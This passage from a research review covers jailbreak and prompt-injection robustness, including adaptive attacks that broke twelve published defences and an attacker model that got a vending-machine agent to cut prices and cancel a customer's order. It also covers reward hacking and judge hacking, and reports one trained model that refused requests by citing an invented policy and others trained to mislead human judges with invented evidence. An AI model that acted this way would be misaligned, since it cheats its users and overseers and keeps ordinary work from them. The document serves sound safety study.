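Chua and colleagues also measured activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer, where the harmfulness signal had returned strongly under PAIR and the role-play attack, and more weakly under the code attack. Apparently, the model did not detect the harm in the request, and detected it in its own answer only when it was too late to refuse. If so, whether the concept failed depends on when one checks. The team then trained models to activate both signals together, which cut the average attack success rate by more than three quarters. However, the training also included examples of explicit refusals, which may explain part of the reduction.

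All of this assumes that the direction represents harm, which *False Sense of Security* (2025) gives reason to doubt. Simple classifiers trained on activations recognised harmful requests with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. They had probably learned superficial patterns in the wording. A direction calculated from one collection of harmful and harmless requests could have the same flaw, so a jailbreak that rewords a request might change the signal without changing any judgement about harm.

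The capability-gap curve therefore measures behaviour. It doesn't bound the rate of misclassification, because a model can answer a request that it classified correctly or refuse one that it misclassified. Researchers could measure misclassification separately by asking each target after each attack whether the request was harmful, and plotting the answers against the same gap.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, asked such questions of models retrained to be harmful, and the results depended on the retraining method. Models trained by trial and error, with rewards for harmful answers, complied almost every time, yet still rated the same requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Models trained to imitate harmful answers mostly lost the ability to recognise these violations. Zhao and colleagues had found that harmful retraining barely changed the internal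 signal, but a model's stated judgement can differ from its activations.

The difference mattered in practice for one of the two model families. On a scale from 1 to 5, an instruction to reflect on safety first lowered the harmfulness of the reward-trained Qwen model's answers from 5.0 to 1.0, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 for the imitation-trained one. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that a model must still recognise harm for such reminders to work. Their Llama results don't fit that conclusion well, because the instruction lowered the score about as much after imitation (4.9 to 2.5) as after reward training (5.0 to 2.7), although the imitation-trained model had lost most of its explicit judgement.

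## Attackers trained for the task and defences tested against them

The attackers in the capability-gap experiments were mostly general-purpose models, whose strength came from their general ability. Attackers can also gain strength by practising the task itself, and in Go this mattered more. The best recent evidence from language models mainly concerns prompt injection. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages for its user may find text planted by a stranger, such as an instruction to forward private files. The agent has to apply a concept like "instruction I should follow" and treat the planted text only as information. As with refusals, researchers measure behaviour, so they count a failure whenever the agent does what the attacker wanted, even if it recognised the trick.

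### Twelve defences that had looked robust

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted existing kinds of attack to each defence and ran them with plenty of computing power. Its automated methods all tried candidate attacks, scored the results and used the scores to produce better candidates.

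| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
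| A separate filter model | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 95% |
| A hidden check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The earlier evaluations overstated robustness because their attackers were weak. Many reused a fixed list of attacks that had worked on older models. Others ran a limited standard search without adapting it to the defence. MetaSecAlign reported that the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time in a common test of AI agents. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time against the same defence in the same setting.

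Defences that relied on training had the further problem of overfitting to the limited collection of attacks their developers had trained them on. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training on images has worked only when developers compute new attacks against the current model throughout training, and then only against the kind of attack used.

The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defence works, and 95% of the time with full details. Most of its success therefore did not depend on knowing the defence.

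The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, with all their attempts pooled, succeeded 100% of the time. This compares one search method with a crowd, but it still shows that the automated attacks missed weaknesses that people could find.

These results give little information about the shape of a robustness curve. Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took, and the success rates aren't comparable between defences because the tests differed. But the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks has persisted in newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working on those two models, while attacks that adapt to the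 replies accounted for most of the remaining failures.

### Training attacker and defender together

OpenAI has since trained an attacker on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards, while its opponents learned to resist it. Each round of training works as follows:

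1. The system picks a task for the defender, such as answering a question from a user's files, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting private data out.
2. The attacker gets control of one thing the defender will read, such as a single search result.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, reads the responses and submits a final version.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the final version obeys the rules and achieves the goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the original task.
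5. Both models update on the results.

The defender's second condition matters because an agent that ignored everything it read would resist every injection and be useless.

In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often ended up using a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 production model. The team calls it the largest published safety training run of its kind.

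Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. They removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it could not test its attacks. It did much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still. They caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

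The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more useful here because GPT-Red is the same model with extra training. Their general ability should be similar, so the capability-gap formula would predict similar success for both. Yet GPT-Red succeeded more often after the same number of test queries. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, the two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red broke harder ones. Testing the attackers only on easy targets could therefore have shown no effect of training.

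GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

### The grid of attackers and defenders

In a smaller experiment, the team saved copies of the attacker and the defender at successive stages of training and played them against each other. Later attackers were better at breaking every saved defender, with few exceptions. This grid is the nearest thing yet to a robustness curve over trained adversaries. Here is a made-up example of such a grid, with attack success rates:

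| | Early defender | Middle defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Middle attacker | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Late attacker | 80% | 55% | 30% |

Each column is the curve for one fixed defender, which fails more often as the attacker gets more training. The diagonal shows the contest as it happened, where the attacker's success rate stayed at 30% even though both sides improved. In the real experiment, the attacker's success against the current defender rose and fell as the attacker found a new approach, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on.

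The real grid has two limitations as a robustness curve. The training stages are in order but have no unit, so we can't say how much the failure rate rises when training doubles. More training also doesn't always make an attacker stronger in general. When the team trained attackers against a fixed defender, the attackers got better at beating that defender but did worse than the self-play attackers against other defenders.

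### What GPT-5.6 could resist

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the finished model succeeded in the competition scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of training. On several harder sets of held-out attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%.

These figures differ because they count different things. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the success rate in tests with GPT-Red is the share of all queries to the defender that succeeded, counting rough early drafts. The harder sets contained attacks that had already succeeded, or tasks unlike those in training. For one set, OpenAI ranked attacks by how often they beat a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Other sets came from datasets that OpenAI had left out of training, or from agentic coding, a field it had left out entirely.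 A model that resists most queries in the GPT-Red tests might therefore fail much more often on the harder sets. Grading errors also kept some scores below 100%.

OpenAI later gave the exact figure as 3.77%. Like any rate per attempt, it understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and requests for harmful content, so the results are weaker evidence about those. But the competition exercise left out the extra safeguards that OpenAI's products add around the model, so real attackers should succeed less often.

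A more serious limitation is that the latest of GPT-Red's listed training opponents is GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.6 but had not trained against it. The figure below 4% is therefore comparable to the original Go attacker's result against the improved KataGo, not to the results of attackers retrained against that version.

### Hours of expert work

Outside testers often measure safeguards by how long an expert needs to defeat them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute had found one in every system it tested. Like the compute needed to reach 50% risk, expert time gives only the point on the curve where a defence fails.

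The Decoder, a technology news site, reported AISI's result for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's system card describes the tests of GPT-5.6:

| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading system from 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | A publicly known weakness was enough |
| Another, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | AISI had to develop a new attack |
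| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | 6 hours | OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and AISI couldn't verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Cyber | Often "within hours" | Testers could see a safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier results |

The first two rows show a real improvement of about 40 times. The later rows concern another kind of misuse and, for GPT-5.6, testers with information that ordinary attackers lack, so they don't show that progress stopped. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team came up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. A defence that takes the team six hours to break could therefore be stronger than one that took it seven hours a year earlier, when it had less experience.

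Expert time also varies a lot within a single model. Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted human attackers. Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between a target's ability and its resistance when the attackers were models.

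Computing power is not a straightforward substitute for expert time. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. The best one succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on 0% after OpenAI added further protections. AISI's experts still found working jailbreaks in every round of testing, and the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

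Testers can reach different verdicts on the same model in the same month. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports identical tests of four models in July 2026. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, withstood its attacks. AISI's results show that stronger or better-informed attackers could do more.

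### How a better attacker moves the whole curve

A robustness curve over the number of tries applies only to the attacker used to measure it. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its drafts after reading the defender's responses succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate tries. In the competition scenarios, training raised success again at the same number of queries. The defender was the same in each comparison, but the better attacker had a higher success curve. Measuring only GPT-5.5's attacks would not have shown how far GPT-Red's curve would lie above GPT-5.5's.

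Collections of attacks go out of date in the same way. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, once the team had corrected one grading error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,810 attacks from the early 2026 rounds of an arena run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 tries was 27.0%. The newer test also covered more kinds of task and allowed more tries, so better attacks may explain only part of the difference.

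Keeping a strong attacker is more useful than keeping its attacks. Researchers took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against one of nine defenders and replayed them on the other eight. The attacks often failed, although the same version of GPT-Red could find different attacks that worked on those models.

### Whether the robustness extends to unseen attackers

Training against strong attackers also helps against attacks not used in training. In Wallace and colleagues' controlled experiments, defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning improved faster on held-out tests than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, and they ended up more robust. GPT-5.6 also resisted more than half of the attacks in agentic coding, a setting its robustness training had not covered.

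But the gains depend on what the training covers. GPT-5.6 improved greatly on prompt injection, while its resistance to jailbreaks, measured without the surrounding safeguards, stayed about the same as GPT-5.5's. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had further robustness training and refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better than earlier models against jailbreak attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from the ones it trained against. This is good evidence that the robustness generalizes to some extent, though OpenAI chose both sets of attackers.

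Astra's prompt-injection results allow a rough comparison between GPT-Red, an attacker used in its training, and outside attacks. GPT-Red's success rate per query fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 to 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold drop. On Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 tries fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If every try had the same chance of success, the rate per try would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, or 3.5-fold. The tests differ in other ways, and the per-try figures would change if some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. Still, the results are what one would expect if training against GPT-Red protects best against GPT-Red and only partly against other attackers.

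Gray Swan's attacks were also a fixed collection, drawn from rounds held before Astra's release. A harder test would train a new attacker against the finished Astra and record how much computing power the attacker needs to reach a given success rate, as Tseng and colleagues did with each new version of KataGo.

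## Learned reward scores under increasing optimisation

OpenAI built GPT-Red to make other models fail. Ordinary chatbot training isn't meant to do this, but it also searches for outputs that another model scores highly, and some of those high scores are mistakes.

The scoring model is usually a reward model. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same request, many thousands of times, and record which answer they prefer. A neural network then learns to give every answer a score r, such that people prefer answer i to answer j with probability

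1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)))

An answer that scores one point more than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points more should win 95%. The network has approximately learned the concept "an answer people would prefer", and its score is a proxy for what people would say if asked.

Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods favour high-scoring answers even when the score is undeserved. If the reward model has learned from its examples that longer answers are better, both will favour padding.

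*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares picking the answer with the highest reward score to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The top-scoring answer out of a thousand is likewise probably one that the reward model overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone starts optimising for it.

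### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to grade every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights as the reference standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of those labels, and optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores of the same answers rose and then fell. The decline was weaker with larger proxies.

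Concept fidelity would be the share of answer pairs that the proxy ranks in the same order as the gold model, which the gold score doesn't measure. A falling gold score shows that the proxy is now selecting worse answers, but not how often it ranks a pair wrongly.

The horizontal axis shows how far optimisation has moved the language model from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the optimised model gives, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average over its answers. If every answer it gives is ten times as likely as before, the KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.3. Gao and colleagues used the square root, d = √KL, and found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

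best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β) above the starting model's score. The gain falls to zero at d = α/β.

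Best-of-n needs no measurement to find its place on the axis, because

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, so d is about 1.35. The table shows the gain for a made-up proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
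| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The first 16 answers bring most of the benefit, and the decline is slow because d grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000, so it is better supported than most fitted curves.

Reinforcement learning moves a model much further than best-of-n does. Its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning also needs more KL to reach the peak and to pass it, so d can't be used to compare the strength of the two methods. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

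Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, hoping to keep the model where the proxy is reliable. In these experiments, the penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL distance from the initial model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

### Why the true score can fall

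An imperfect proxy doesn't have to cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score, which makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking of answers correct.

Random noise doesn't cause a decline either, if it is independent of quality and both follow a bell curve. Suppose quality and noise vary equally. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, one of four categories from earlier work. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned from, and patterns such as "longer is better" no longer hold. In causal Goodhart, the proxy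 rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. In adversarial Goodhart, the optimised system deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

The initial rise has a simpler explanation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the quality of each answer as a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain can't exceed σ√(2 × KL), however good the proxy. For the best of 16 answers, this limit is 1.92σ, and selecting with a perfect judge would give a gain of about 1.77σ.

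The number of comparisons used to train the proxy sets a second ceiling, which grows roughly as √(log M) for M comparisons. Squaring the number of comparisons raises this ceiling by only about 41%. The team tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √(log M) closely, but for the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for √(log M). These fits of the peak's height don't test the formula for the decline.

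Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n, given some standard assumptions, the true score must rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as n increases. With positive constants, the best-of-n formula describes only a rise followed by a fall.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

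For instance, if the chance of an error above t is 1/t², the starting model gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a million times. If the model is changed to give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before, its average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. If it instead gives answers with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the average still rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.001. A model can therefore get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its answers are no better than before.

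If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, producing errors above 1,000 even 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality grow without limit. They concede that errors probably aren't independent of true quality in practice, so light tails alone don't guarantee a good result.

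The theorem shows that such failures exist, not that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit rules them out. Kwa and colleagues consider them more likely when developers hold KL at a fixed target. They found two open reward models consistent with light tails. They also searched for token strings with very high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would have increased KL by about 13 units and the average score by about 0.02. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially. Heavy-tailed error is therefore a serious possibility for future sources of reward, but it is a poor explanation for the declines seen so far.

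### Tests with newer models and judges

The rise and fall also appears in methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Developers now often use a language model as the judge, sometimes with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared training on medical questions with a weak grader and with a strong one. Three leading models then checked each criterion that the grader had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.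 On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

In other experiments, optimisation never helped. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, rewarding them when a judge model rated their answers correct. The problems have known answers, so this experiment comes closer to measuring concept fidelity. The table shows results for a model with 0.5 billion weights. The last two columns use a cut-off at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

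| Judge | Model's accuracy at start | After 150 steps | Wrong answers accepted at start | In steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion weights | 33% | 2% | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% | 9% | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% | 25% | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33% | 30% | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% | 33% | 16% | 47% |

Rewarding this model for answers that were actually correct didn't detectably improve it either, so the judges can't fully explain the lack of improvement. But a 1.5-billion-weight model improved by 5.4 percentage points when rewarded for correct answers, and didn't detectably improve when rewarded by any of the judges.

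Wang also tested whether the judge's lead in ability over the model determines how soon the judge is fooled. In both comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, 3.5 times sooner in one and 1.9 times in the other. The judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones better predicted how badly it was eventually fooled. Twelve combinations of model and judge are too few to formally separate the two explanations, but the results are evidence against treating equal leads in ability as equally safe.

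*Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, also found an immediate decline. Accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01 during those steps, so a developer who relied on a small KL divergence as a sign of safety would have missed the decline.

### What makes a proxy hold up

A judge's accuracy on ordinary examples does not reliably predict how well it works when a model is optimised against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion weights and a 32-billion-weight gold judge. Judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories, but judges that answered immediately produced better writers, according to the gold judge, in seven of eight comparisons.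 One reasoning judge also produced a better writer when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Larger judges generally helped, as in the 2022 experiment.

The kind of error in a judge also affects whether and when a model learns to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. The bonus was the same size in all eight set-ups, but the model began exploiting it between steps 68 and 478 in six of them and never did in the other two. The model tended to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers.

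Evidence on the effect of the optimised model's size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion weights, whose gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Mahmoud and colleagues saw nearly the same growth in wrongly credited criteria at 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. But with reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues' largest writer peaked at around step 130 and the next largest at around step 320, while the two smallest were near their best at the end, around step 460. These peaks are measured in steps rather than KL divergence, so the results don't directly conflict. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards.

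Developers can also retrain the reward model on the optimised model's new answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if α and β stay constant, spreading a distance d over k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round in a simulated benchmark. Retraining changes the proxy, which is the defender here, so a curve measured on its first version gives little information about its last.

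### When the gold standard is fooled too

All the gold-model experiments depend on the gold model scoring answers accurately, however strong the optimisation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the gold model failed to do this. They trained judges on the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, which served as the gold model. When they trained models against judges that didn't reason, the gold score rose and then fell, as in the 2022 experiments. The gold score climbed to a very high level when the judges had learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning.

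The answers, however, were bad, because the trained model had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented policy against them, and declare the refusal appropriate. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 still rated these answers highly, and GPT-4.1 preferred the small model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A plot of the gold score would therefore have shown a large improvement.

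The problem also appears in the story-writing results, in a milder form. In one set-up, 94% of the stories from the best version of a highly rated writer began with the same line. A different judge model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the immediate-answer side in 42, which is close to chance.

A rubric can mislead even a competent grader. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three leading models to compare answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including particular content, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults.

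Gao and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their own design, which leaves out any difference between the answers people choose and the answers they want. Optimisation can widen that difference, because training against human evaluators can make the evaluators wrong more often.

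## Human judges advised by increasingly persuasive AI

Most of the judges in the reward experiments were models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to human judges when a chatbot is trained for approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Approval without accuracy

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on test cases of their own. As reference standards, the study used the answers of readers with no time limit for the reading task and a full set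 of automatic tests for the programming task.

| Task and source of reward | Answers approved | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot reward model | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

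The models barely improved at either task. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The readers still used their full three minutes and the student programmers spent slightly longer than before, so people weren't making less effort. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few simple tests that the students wrote.

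In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the reading task. It cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the model lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to sound right. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human part of the study, and accept that training for human approval can create incentives to mislead.

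The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary chatbot training misleads people this much. It is better evidence of how people judge answers from a model whose training favored answers that sound right. Given the same time and the same kind of question, they approved wrong answers 18 to 24 percentage points more often after that training.

### A test whose answer the judge can't look up

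Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made the judges' task harder by hiding the story from them. The questions were about science-fiction stories and came from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues also used. Most people who had 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. The judge saw the question and two possible answers. Advisers who had read the story could quote short extracts from it, which the software marked as genuine.

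The experimenter can score the judges against a reference standard, the untimed readers' answer, which the judges can't check. An overseer might similarly have to assess a claim about something only the AI system knows. Judge accuracy on these questions is then concept fidelity for "true answer".

Michael and colleagues compared two forms of exchange:

- In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer assigned at random, which is false half the time, and the judge can ask questions.
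- In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers, and the judge can question both.

The judges were always people. With human advisers, many of them from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies. Consultants who argued for the false answer persuaded judges 40% of the time. If exactly half the consultants were honest, judges must have believed the honest ones about 88% of the time.

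With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges reached the right answer 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. They were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the false answer (87%) than when it argued for the true one (74%), perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to notice, while judges still had some doubt when it was honest.

If skilled debaters count as stronger advisers than GPT-4, stronger advisers raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, but the judges' mistakes suggest a reason for the pattern. In 52% of the wrong judgements in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would presumably hide it better. In 46% of the wrong judgements in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important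 evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. But greater skill would help dishonest debaters too. The 19 participants also took turns as judges and advisers, so these judges knew the advisers' tricks better than most people would.

### Judge accuracy as advisers become more persuasive

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied persuasiveness in smaller steps in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used best-of-n sampling, with a second model picking the argument most likely to convince a judge. This second model couldn't see the story, so it selected for persuasiveness rather than truth. In some versions the adviser also revised its argument after criticism.

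The team measured a consultant's persuasiveness by how often the judge accepted its answer, and a debater's by its Elo rating from a tournament between 20 versions of four models. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself and recorded how often the judge chose the true answer. Model judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. When advisers chose the best of 16 arguments, GPT-4-Turbo as judge was right 76% of the time in debates and 54% in consultancies, compared with 48% without an adviser.

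Human judges did better on the same kind of question, answering 88% correctly in debates, 78% in consultancies and 60% without an adviser. But they saw advisers of only one strength, so the rising and falling curves come only from model judges.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters instead of selecting among their arguments. A small Llama 3 model debated copies of itself, and training favoured speeches that raised a judge model's confidence in the speaker's side. Its win rate against other versions from the same training rose from 31% to 67%. The debates were judged by a version of GPT-4-Turbo that had learned from human verdicts, not by people. This judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, although training did not reward the debaters for accuracy. Consultants trained in the same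 way also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy when judging them showed no trend.

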